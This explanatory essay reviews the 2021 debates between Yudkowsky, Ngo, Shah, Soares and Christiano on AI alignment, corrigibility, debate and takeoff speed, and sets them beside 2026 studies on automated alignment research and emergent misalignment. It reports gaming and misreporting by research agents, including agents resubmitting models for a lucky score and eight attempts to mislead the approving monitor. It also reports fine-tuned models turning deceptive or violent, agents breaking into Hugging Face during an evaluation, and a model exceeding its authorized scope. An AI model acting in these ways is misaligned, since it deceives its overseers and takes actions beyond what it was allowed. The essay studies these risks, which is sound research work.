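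Yudkowsky's main objection was that an AI weakened in this way couldn't do anything decisive. Ngo suggested that it could monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could cooperate without suspecting each other of racing in secret. Or it could produce arguments compelling enough to convince world leaders to hold AI back. Yudkowsky thought that no government would accept enough monitoring for the first plan to work, and that the second would require superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain in which to attempt alignment. The only decisive task he could imagine for an AI barely smarter than a human was building an aligned AI, and he thought people could trust it with that task only if it was already fully aligned.

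### Plans that people carry out

Ngo also suggested that an AI could write down its plans and leave people to act on them. Yudkowsky asked why that would be safer. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines as strings of DNA, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the strings straight to a laboratory or a person reads them and retypes them into an email, since the person has no idea what the strings will do.

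Ngo then asked why a planner could not be non-consequentialist about the plans it produces, just as the visual cortex recognizes a cat without pursuing any goal. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path through time to an outcome, so any plan that works is consequentialist in his sense of the word, whatever produced it.

Ngo next described a planner that receives a hypothetical situation and reports what would achieve a goal there. It reasons about consequences but does not choose its words to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably safer. He doubted that training would reliably produce one, and he thought a plan that would kill its readers in the hypothetical situation might also kill them in the real one. People could also give the planner the real world as its hypothetical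 situation. When Soares noted that describing a plan still differs from executing it, Yudkowsky answered that one line of code would turn a system that does the first into one that does the second.

That answer shows that such planners are easy to misuse. Ngo accepted this, and told Shah that plenty of people would be willing to do potentially world-destroying things with narrow AI. But the answer does not show that careful people are in danger if they leave the line of code out. Their safety depends on whether they can understand the plan before they follow it. Yudkowsky thinks they could not understand a plan strong enough to matter. To illustrate an alternative that is perfectly safe but useless, he described a program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to go and save the world.

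### Limits on a planner's reasoning

A developer might instead try to control what a planner thinks about. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that it would have to spend so little time on this that it never finished the thought.

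Ngo also thought developers could penalize detail in an AI's plans, so that only a broad outline got through, with little room for anything hostile to the reader. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good. For his paperclip-making time machine, deceiving the people nearby would be just another output that leads to paperclips. Ngo was asking about systems somewhat more capable than human researchers, but Yudkowsky answered about one that could build nanotechnology, because he thought nothing weaker would help.

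Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing about an AI that understands nanomachines but never learns about people, much as a beaver builds dams without being a general engineer. Yudkowsky said this was perhaps possible but would not happen by default. Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had learned to do. Yudkowsky thought the question might be a crux for him. He said that if the two tasks posed the same kind of challenge, people could go ahead with an AlphaFold 3 that was just as safe, but he did not believe the challenges were the same.

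He does not reject such limits in principle. He guessed that the first alignment solution anyone could deploy would consist almost entirely of keeping the AI away from topics it doesn't need. According to Shah's draft, he objects more narrowly that constraints tend to weaken the planning that makes the system useful, and that on the current trajectory the first AGI will probably lack such constraints.

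### Deference to a user

Ngo's remaining proposal was a system that mainly aims to produce plans with certain properties, not all of which concern the outcome. One example is deference to the user. A deferential planner would reject a plan that involved deceiving its user, however good the result.

Ngo saw no reason why a mind could not have obedience as its rough goal as easily as making paperclips. With enough training data that rewarded obedience, he expected it to become a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky asked sarcastically whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximize genetic fitness, which people do not consciously pursue even though natural selection favored it above all. Ngo answered that our ancestors could not have aimed at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. His reply has some force, since a system trained on a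 lot of human writing will have been exposed to the concept of obedience many times.

Yudkowsky maintained that even if developers could choose a system's inner desires directly, a desire for paperclips would be much easier to instill than deference. He put off the full explanation, but Soares later supplied much of it with a comparison to a laser. A simpler problem is that a system rewarded for plans people approve may learn to seek approval, and a search for whatever makes people press "approve" is still a search over outcomes. The evidence on whether deference learned on easy tasks would generalize to dangerous ones comes from other experiments.

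### An alignment result that people check

Suppose developers ask an AI for a way to train its more capable successor never to deceive anyone. The AI returns a method, an argument that it works, and experiments on small models. A team of researchers then has a month to decide whether to use the method.

Ngo thinks this can go well if the AI is good at research and poor at long-range scheming. Shah suggested that one assistant might inspect a neural network and give its parts names people understand, or rewrite the network as readable computer code. Another could search for inputs that make the successor behave badly, and developers could train on those inputs or keep them as a test. He thought a system could know a lot about how a network's activity relates to human concepts without being very general. Each piece of the result would be small enough for people to test, and checking an answer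 is often much easier than finding it. Shah expects failure only if the AI becomes clever enough to defeat the checks before it is useful enough.

Yudkowsky expects the project to fail before the month of checking begins. He argues that an AI able to invent a method that really would control a superintelligence must understand minds and AI code at a level that is already lethal. He expects a weaker AI to return something harmless that leaves the problem unsolved. He therefore called AI that does alignment research an extreme case of asking for nonwet water, because the ability that makes the result useful also makes the AI dangerous.

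In a chat with Shah on 6 November 2021, he separated three things people might mean by AI helping with alignment. First, very intelligent systems might hand over a textbook from the future, which would be decisive, but he thought such systems would kill everyone. Second, systems might help with literature reviews, which he considered safe and nearly useless. If reviews could save the world, he said, people should already be spending at least $50 million on them. Third, researchers might use training tricks and labeled data to translate parts of a network into human language. He had many such ideas and guessed that about one in twenty would work, but he expected them to yield only clearer evidence that the systems were planning to kill people, with no way to stop it.

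Shah said he meant the training tricks, and added that his search for bad inputs would change the system as well as reveal its flaws. He then remarked that AI help was "not in fact the crux of disagreement", and that they really disagreed about how hard it is to align large, opaque networks by any means. This seems right, because modest help from AI may be enough to finish the job if ordinary methods nearly work, but if those methods are hopeless, only the textbook would be enough.

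The researchers could also approve a bad method even if nobody is trying to deceive them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets sabotage aside and assumes that the AI has no hidden objective. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a test on small models implies about a stronger one. It argues that an AI trained to win approval on those tasks will make mistakes, and that these will tend to be mistakes its reviewers miss.

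Bowkis and colleagues also consider ten papers that each give evidence that the next system is safe. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance that the system is scheming starts at 50%, and each paper is certain to come out favorably if the system is safe but has a 50% chance of doing so if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten favorable results cut the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the papers come out favorably whether or not the system is scheming. Ten favorable results then cut the chance of scheming only to about 9%, even though no paper contains an error.

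Scientists in most fields find such mistakes later, when something fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because the failure might be the release of a dangerous system. Their argument weakens Ngo's and Shah's case even if Yudkowsky is wrong about everything else, since a harmless assistant is not useful if people cannot tell which of its results are true.

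### What research agents had done by September 2026

Nobody could try the experiment in 2021, but by 2026 AI agents were doing some alignment research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, examined how well a weak model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that surpasses them. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. According to Anthropic, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, working from four of the most promising earlier methods. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The paper concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical. But the models were small, and The Decoder reported that the result did not hold in production.

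*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Its ten known failures include deception, flattery of the user's opinions (*sycophancy*) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and shared the results. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

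The agents tried to improve three to five safety tests at once. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, so going from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test fails to improve. A separate monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

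For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had not seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

The study also included 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven failures these people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

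One experiment came closer to the situation that Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing against that kind of audit, so the score may overstate how well its method works.

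Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method. The numbers are small, but the eight cases are a mild version of what Yudkowsky feared, since the agents were trying to get past the monitor so they could get a score.

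Agents did much worse on questions with no score to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers at Princeton and other institutions took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The study covered only two papers, and it is only indirect evidence about alignment because the questions came from AI research generally.

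In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the company's definition of this as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. For now, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people decide what needs doing and several agents take on limited pieces of the work. At the same time as the post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that faster progress was creating new dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

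### How each side can read the results

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did what Shah had meant in 2021, trying out training tricks on networks that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky never denied that AI could improve a safety benchmark this way, and he had expected such tricks to work sometimes but still fall short. Chen and colleagues picked failures that researchers could already measure, which they contrast with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Most of the decisive work is hard to supervise, and the 2026 agents got stuck on open-ended questions.

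Ngo was still partly right. As he expected, AI has done useful research before becoming able to take over the world. Yudkowsky had named writing AI code as one of the especially dangerous parts of solving alignment, yet agents now write training code for two days at a time without disaster. He could answer that he meant designing a new kind of mind, and the context supports that reading, but at the least the danger begins at a more advanced stage than his remark suggested.

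Ngo's idea of a forgetful researcher looks less promising. Chen and colleagues' agents start each round in a fresh session, but they carry a memory file from one round to the next and read one another's findings. Without the shared forum, the agents closed 17% of the distance on sycophancy instead of 23%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the evidence is weak. But if the difference holds up, developers who want results will have a reason to give their agents the continuity that Ngo hoped to leave out.

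The failure on open-ended questions fits both views. Ngo and Shah can expect gradual improvement, with people supplying the judgment in the meantime. In 2021 Soares predicted that shallow systems would neither save nor destroy the world, and that the real difficulties would begin when AI could make deep, coherent plans. He would have expected an agent at this stage to do the engineering but miss the point of the research.

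For Yudkowsky to be proved wrong, an AI would have to solve a problem that people have tried and failed to solve. A good candidate is designing a capable system that lets its operators shut it down, which MIRI's workshop failed to do. Other researchers would have to confirm the solution and find that it still worked on a much stronger model. Separate tests would have to show that the AI that produced it could not carry out long plans or outwit its reviewers. Yudkowsky could still object that the world had not yet been saved. Ngo complained in 2021 that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", and the complaint is fair unless Yudkowsky's side says beforehand which lesser achievement would count against his view.

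Ngo and Shah's view would be hard to defend if agents stayed stuck on open questions until they also became good at long-range planning and at predicting their reviewers, because AI would then never be both useful enough and safe. Researchers could look for this by repeating the test on unpublished papers with each new model and measuring the model's skill at manipulation at the same time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the checking directly, by having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with its own AI assistants, tries to find them. If the searchers missed more errors with each generation of agents, Shah could no longer rely on people noticing where a plan leads.

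## Whether goals learned in training hold up in more capable systems

The kind of AI assistant Shah and Ngo hoped for would learn good behavior on tasks that people can check, and would then have to behave just as well on tasks they can't. Shah and Yudkowsky argued about this over several days in November 2021. Yudkowsky granted that learning sometimes carries over to very unfamiliar conditions, but he told Shah, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". He expected that an AI working on harder problems would keep its skill at bringing about outcomes but lose its readiness to accept correction.

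In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah describes a system that first learns from video games, text, images, puzzles and simple robot tasks. Its developers then have it write replies to tweets and emails, and ask people which replies are good. The system is not yet clever enough to fool the raters or to harm anyone with its replies, so the ratings are mostly right. Later, someone asks it to design nanomachines, a task unlike anything in its training. Shah saw no particular reason for the result to be safe and no strong reason for it to be unsafe. He would not be hugely shocked if the system had learned what people want from the easy cases alone. Yudkowsky was confident that the result would be unsafe.

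Yudkowsky argued that including the dangerous tasks in training would not solve the problem, because a superintelligent system's first output on such a task would kill the people meant to rate it. Even if they survived, there might be no good outputs to reward, or they might not be able to tell good outputs from bad ones.

### Why skill might carry further than goals

Yudkowsky's view rests partly on a difference between beliefs and goals. The forum comment *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard* says that reality "bites back" for beliefs but not for preferences. An AI with a false belief about how proteins fold will make bad predictions and fail at many tasks, so almost any training that rewards success will push it toward the truth. An AI with the wrong goal may do all of those tasks perfectly. It goes wrong only when its goal and its developers' goal require different actions,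 and the training may include no such cases. The comment concludes that developers must specify preferences directly, whereas an AI will form an accurate picture of the world if it is trained to score well on any of many simple measures.

Soares gave Shah a similar argument. He wrote that ways of thinking that work in many fields are implicit in every problem an AI faces, and that training reinforces them "day in and day out". He argued that the values people want the AI to have are not implicit in those problems and have no simple boundary. Shah replied that many human values are implicit in text on the internet, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from those values.

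His reply gives good reason to expect that an advanced AI will understand what people value, but it does not show that the AI will act on that understanding. The forum comment accepts that the AI will understand but denies that it will act accordingly. Shah had considered this gap between understanding and acting. He expected an AGI to already have the relevant concepts from early training, and asked whether it would be so shocking if gradient descent connected them to its behavior in the right way. He did not predict this for GPT-3, because he thought it lacked the concepts.

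Yudkowsky's main example of goals that stop matching what training selected for is again human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors with higher *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives passed on. It produced creatures with many separate desires that matched this standard well enough at the time. A taste for rich food, for example, kept people healthy when there was no ice cream. Once people could change their surroundings, their abilities still worked, but their desires no longer matched genetic fitness.

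Ngo had pointed out that our ancestors had no concept of fitness to aim at. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a mutation that makes an animal dislike rotten food is much more likely to arise than one that makes it both want descendants and know that eating rotten food will reduce their number.

The example shows that a strong selection process can produce a capable mind with aims other than those it was selected for, but a single case is little evidence of how often this happens. Shah agreed that the problem was fundamental, but saw it as a possible failure rather than an almost certain one. Unlike natural selection, AI developers can also examine a system partway through training and change the training if they find an unintended goal, though this helps only if they can recognize such a goal.

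Shah also complained that when he asked why an AI's goals would be bad, people often described what a capable system with bad goals would do, which he called circular. He suggested four possible reasons and asked whether they were Yudkowsky's: good goals are a tiny fraction of all goals, small errors in feedback are fatal, a hostile AI may behave well until it can win, and humans are the only available example.

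In a follow-up that closed their exchange, Yudkowsky repeated the argument from evolution and added one that applies even if training works perfectly. Suppose people rate videos of events as good or bad. Their ratings record judgments shaped by the usual human biases, such as treating losses and gains differently, rather than what is really good. An AI that learned exactly what produces the ratings would learn those errors too. It would correctly conclude that it could score higher by manipulating the raters or taking physical control of the signal. More data would not help, because the AI would have made no mistake about the goal as defined by the ratings.

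This second argument is harder for Shah to answer because, if it is right, accurate learning is itself dangerous. But it holds only if the AI ends up caring about the rating itself. Shah hoped for an AI that uses the ratings to work out what people want, and the two men had already discussed one such design.

### An AI that is unsure what people want

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), the AI tries to maximize a measure of value that it does not know, and treats human behavior as evidence about it. While it is unsure, it has reason to ask useful questions, avoid irreversible actions, and prefer steps that look good on any reasonable guess about that measure. Shah raised CIRL in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that effective plans are coherent, because it suggested that a coherent planner could still defer to people in these ways.

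Yudkowsky replied that such an AI defers only until it has learned enough, after which it stops listening and does not let anyone shut it down. He said that would be fine if it had learned the right values, but nobody knows a rule for inferring values from behavior that would lead to them. He argued that a weak version would look perfectly friendly, grabbing the hand of someone about to fall off a cliff, but a stronger and more reflective one would see that its long-term aims had nothing to do with human ones. Soares added that the purpose of corrigibility is to survive a failure to get the design right the first time, and that CIRL does not help with that.

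After some confusion over the word "corrigibility", the participants found they agreed on more than had first appeared. All of them accepted that a coherent planner can aim to find out what is good. Soares thought the hard part was pointing a powerful system at that aim, or at any chosen aim. Shah then summarized what he took to be MIRI's view of the difficulty, which was that even if developers could train on exactly the right target, the system might end up pursuing something else that had merely coincided with the target during training. Soares called this summary "passable".

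The remaining disagreement was about confidence. Shah said he often agreed that people would have to solve each problem to guarantee safety, but he did not conclude that they were nearly certain to die without a solution. He mentioned, without endorsing it, an uharitable reading in which MIRI assumed the worst whenever it lacked an ironclad argument for safety. Yudkowsky compared the problem to rocketry, where the strains are large compared with what the materials can bear, so design errors rarely make a rocket perform better than expected. The comparison works if good goals, like an intact rocket, need many things to go right at once, but Shah doubted that they do.

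### Two AIs and a human judge

On 13 November Shah asked why Yudkowsky was so pessimistic about having a human and an AI together supervise another AI, so that the supervisor is smarter than the system it supervises. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete version, and Shah described *debate*. A person asks a question, and two copies of the same neural network each give an answer and then argue. A human judge picks the better answer, the winner earns a reward, and the developers update the network. The questions start with theorems and matters of fact, move on to things like whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and end with what to do next to carry out a pivotal act.

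Yudkowsky suggested that a last-stage answer might be to email a certain DNA sequence to a certain address, then mix the proteins that arrive in salt water at 2 degrees. Shah accepted the example, but he wanted the judge to assess the reasoning as well as the result. He thought that if the training generalized perfectly, the plan should be supported by a large tree of arguments, and a person should be able to follow each branch.

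Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do if each AI says that the other's plan is murderous. The question arises only if somebody has stopped the two copies from cooperating against the judge. Shah worried that a smart AI might notice it was playing against itself and decline to compete. He also thought supervision might fail because an AI knows more about its own thinking than its supervisors do. It might earn rewards for bad behavior that they miss, much as a student can get plagiarism past a cleverer teacher. He thought research on debate, on reading networks' internal workings and on deliberately trying to make systems fail could deal with this.

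But Yudkowsky expected the scheme to break down much earlier. He did not think a system trained only on text and people's judgments of its text would reason about engineering as well as a smart human before the world ended. He thought humans developed that ability by chipping handaxes and playing with Lego, and he saw no comparable path for gradient descent. In his scenario, a different system, a descendant of MuZero that keeps learning throughout its life, becomes dangerous before the debaters reach that level. Shah agreed that a text-only system was unlikely to keep up, but he thought it would eventually reason that well.

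The research agents of 2026 do a good deal of engineering, at least in machine learning, which suggests that Yudkowsky underestimated the successors to GPT-3. But they also run code and see the results, so they are not a clean test of a system that has only been exposed to text.

Shah then asked Yudkowsky what would fail next if a text model did learn to do science and its training generalized as intended. Yudkowsky wanted to know what was inside the network doing the science. When people do science, they propose explanations, look for places where these fail, and repair them, in pursuit of a goal. He thought gradient descent might find a small planner with some unrelated aim, which makes good predictions as long as it expects someone to check. Or it might find dozens of small aims that together produce good predictions during training, as human wants once produced reproductive fitness, but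 produce something quite different in a larger system.

Shah concluded that his question made no sense on Yudkowsky's view, because "generalizes as intended" assumes the whole problem is already solved. Yudkowsky agreed, answering "well YES". Shah, then, sees debate as a method whose weak points researchers can find and repair, while Yudkowsky thinks it does nothing about what the debaters want, which a judge who sees only their arguments cannot find out.

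### What children inherit

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared training an AI to raising a child in a 2022 chat with Yudkowsky, published as "Alexander and Yudkowsky". Parents also train minds that will one day be stronger than they are, and it often goes well. A child punished for stealing could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most children seem to learn at least some of the first. Alexander asked why an AI would not do the same.

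Yudkowsky replied with an old analogy. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but the cold does not contain the instructions for fur. An animal needs more inherited machinery to grow a coat in response to cold than to grow one regardless. He thinks moral upbringing works the same way. In his view, children inherit a list of parts from which ordinary morality can be built, and the right experiences lead them to assemble it. He cited the Soviet Union's failure to raise a new kind of human being, though he called that answer facile. He put more weight on experimental psychology, including the finding that people solve a logic puzzle better when it is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers.

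He also estimated how much genetic information shapes the brain. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs with four possibilities each, or about 750 megabytes. If 90% of it is junk and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, then 7.5 megabytes of instructions shape a brain with 100 trillion connections. Evolution had to fit anything innate into those instructions, one mutation at a time, by reusing what was already there. For example, people could already predict others by imagining themselves in their place, so a small change could make them feel some of what they imagined and help them win favors. Gradient descent works on much larger networks and under different pressures, and he saw no reason for it to produce the same solution.

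Alexander wondered whether engineers could copy the brain's structure, supply the same experiences and get the same result, and had expected the answer to be yes almost by definition. After Yudkowsky's reply, he saw that he had treated two kinds of learning as one. Evolution built the human brain, which then learns during childhood by a different method, whereas in current AI one process does both jobs at once. An AI that gets a bad score for stealing therefore has nothing like a child's inherited response to punishment.

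This takes away one reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that an AI would learn "don't get caught". Alexander had suggested that a five-year-old who always gets caught might learn "never steal" and fail to revise the rule later. A weak AI with competent supervisors is in a similar position. Yudkowsky denied that children learn not to steal this way, but allowed that a child might learn some other rule this way. If an AI did so, it would still be unclear whether it would keep the rule once it was clever enough to see the exceptions.

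In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said he would expect training to work under four conditions: the AI is used in exactly the circumstances it was trained in, nothing it does in training can hurt anyone, the reward covers everything people want, and its general intelligence stays at or below the human level. Any harmful quirk would then show up in training, and further training could remove it. He thought an AI that plays the video game Minecraft could meet these conditions, but objected that no known task that would save the world meets them. Many ordinary uses of AI come fairly close, so good behavior in those uses is roughly what his view predicts too.

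Soares turned this into a criticism of the field in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022). He argued that most research plans avoid the difficulty because they do not say what would keep an AI's goals in place once its abilities began to generalize much more widely. On Shah's view, this is a smaller fault, because a plan can improve the odds that the goals turn out well without solving the problem.

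### What narrow training does to behavior elsewhere

Yudkowsky wanted to see what feedback teaches a network. In 2021 he hoped that Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory, might train a model to recognize nonviolent text and then vary the text enough to reveal what the model had learned instead. In later experiments on the same question, researchers teach a model something narrow and bad and look at what else changes.

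In the best-known result, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including advice to commit violence for quick cash. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. They have since produced it with bad medical and financial advice, and with *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly.

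Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared the effect across eight openly available models and thirteen training datasets. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so neither the test questions nor further training by itself can explain the effect.

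Their score is the increase in the rate of bad behavior divided by the largest increase possible. If the rate is *r* before training and *r′* after, the score is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). A model that went from deceiving in 60% of cases to 77% would score 0.425. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets.

| Model | Average score, all behaviors | Score for deception | Change in ability, percentage points |
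|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Yudkowsky's side can point to how easily the models' good behavior weakened. Six of the eight changed substantially after a single pass of training on narrow data, and most of those six lost little or no ability. Deception rose in every model, though barely in one, and it was the largest change for nine of the thirteen datasets. Some remedies also seem superficial. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt contained the right trigger. Yudkowsky had predicted something similar in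 2021, when he imagined developers who could remove a system's warning signs but not the underlying problem.

The same results give Shah some support. A model that learns to write unsafe code and then recommends violence has connected two things that people would also call bad. One explanation is that training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already present in the model. If so, the model has a general notion of bad conduct that training can affect, and training might affect a notion of good conduct in the same way. The explanation is still disputed, and the controls do not test the possibility about good conduct, since they show only that training on good answers changed already well-behaved models little.

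The two newest models also changed least, and size made no clear difference. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may have a technical cause rather than reflect better alignment. The researchers used LoRA, a method that uses little compute because it trains only small additions to a network, and in this model they applied it to the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. They also trained each model only once per dataset, so another run might give a somewhat different ranking. Ministral's high score may partly reflect its loss of ability.

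Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to try to teach the narrow task without the wider damage, but found no strong run that learned the task as well and behaved better elsewhere. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training also partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterward. The damage therefore seems to depend partly on what the model had learned earlier, and the results give developers little reason to expect that adjusting the schedule will prevent it.

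A single score can hide much of this. Domingues and colleagues found that 68% of pairs of trained models with identical results on the eight questions most earlier studies used still differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Those questions were especially poor at detecting changes in deception, so a developer who relied on them could unknowingly release a model that had become more deceptive.

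More capable systems have caused problems outside such experiments. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Both cases fit Yudkowsky's claim that skill carries over more readily than restraint, but neither shows whether the systems had goals of their own or were pursuing an assigned task past its limits.

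### How far current models can stand in for stronger ones

None of the experiments on narrow training tests the original claim directly. They change what a model learns while keeping its ability roughly constant, whereas Shah and Yudkowsky were arguing about an AI that becomes much more capable after it has learned its goals. Chen and colleagues' work on automated alignment research comes a little closer, because the agents' training methods also helped larger models. But the developers had to apply the methods again to each larger model, and humans could still supervise all of those models.

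Shah wondered whether the real disagreement was over the need to get alignment right on the first try. He accepted that failure would be fatal with the first superintelligence nobody can control, but he mostly rejected the stronger claim that people can learn almost nothing about that system from work on controllable ones. He could think of three arguments for that stronger claim. Weaker systems may respond well to training only because they lack the core of general intelligence, they may already be hostile and behaving well to survive, or progress may be so fast that nobody has time to study the last safe systems.

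Yudkowsky held a slightly different view, answering that early failures do teach people something. When the researchers at the Dartmouth summer project of the 1950s failed to build strong AI, they learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to solve it. His list of reasons for pessimism, *AGI Ruin*, does not call any of the difficulties it lists impossible to solve given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

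If he is right, a bad result from a current model is more informative than a good one. If a model turns deceptive after a little narrow training, its developers did not instill honesty as firmly as they meant to. A model that stays honest might have the right goal, or it might have a wrong goal that it has not yet needed to lie to achieve. The second possibility is harder to rule out in a model that can tell when it is being tested. Shah can fairly object that this makes the pessimistic view hard to disprove with any system people can safely study.

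Researchers could still measure the trend by training successive models to accept correction, using only easy tasks, and then testing them on much harder tasks that experts can still check. If each model did better on the hard tasks than the last but accepted correction less, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If skill and acceptance of correction improved together over a wide range of ability, Shah's expectation would look more plausible, although the test could not cover tasks too hard for experts to judge.

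## Whether AI progress is gradual

Developers can learn from a weak system's failures only if they have time to study them before a much stronger system arrives. In several sessions between September and November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how much time developers would have. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in an earlier debate in 2008 Hanson had compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which one invention led to the next, as the steam engine led to the railroad. Christiano expects much faster progress than that, but he calls it gradual because the world would change visibly, and a great deal, before anyone built a superintelligence.

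### Christiano's soft takeoff

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano made the testable prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In 2021 he estimated that output was growing 3% to 4% a year, a rate that doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. If he is right, people will see several years of growth far faster than any in modern economic history before output doubles within a year.

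His main reason is that people build a worse version of a technology before they build a better one, and they use the worse version if it is worth anything. He argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half as much and train one that would only transform the world. He told Yudkowsky that if a system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month and would have reached that power first.

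He applied the same reasoning to AI research. At some point AI makes the field progress twice as fast as people could alone. If that first doubling takes a year, the next might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, the series ends within two years of its start, which leaves people little time even though progress never jumps.

Christiano also relied on competition. He thought large jumps happen mostly where few people are working, and that by the time AI was close to transforming the world, companies would have invested so much in it that nobody could easily pull far ahead. He applied this argument to Go. Before DeepMind took up the game, programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by how often they beat one another. DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above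 a system from 2012, or sixteen years of ordinary progress in about five. Christiano at first called this five years ahead of schedule, then revised his estimate to about ten. He still didn't count it against his view, because hardly anyone had invested in Go before a large laboratory arrived.

That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on a further claim, that AGI will come out of a crowded field. Yudkowsky attacked this claim. He pointed out that the Wright brothers were not at the center of transport spending and that the first atomic pile was a small part of military research. Companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI, he argued, while the design that mattered was a prototype outside the main effort. Christiano answered that inventions like the Wright Flyer start out too weak to matter and turn into ordinary industries as people improve them. He regarded nuclear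 weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible, and noted that the country that built them first accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

### Yudkowsky's hard takeoff

Yudkowsky thinks the most likely outcome is that the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year and then everyone dies within seconds. He agreed that every powerful system has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He asked for an example of a company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its value.

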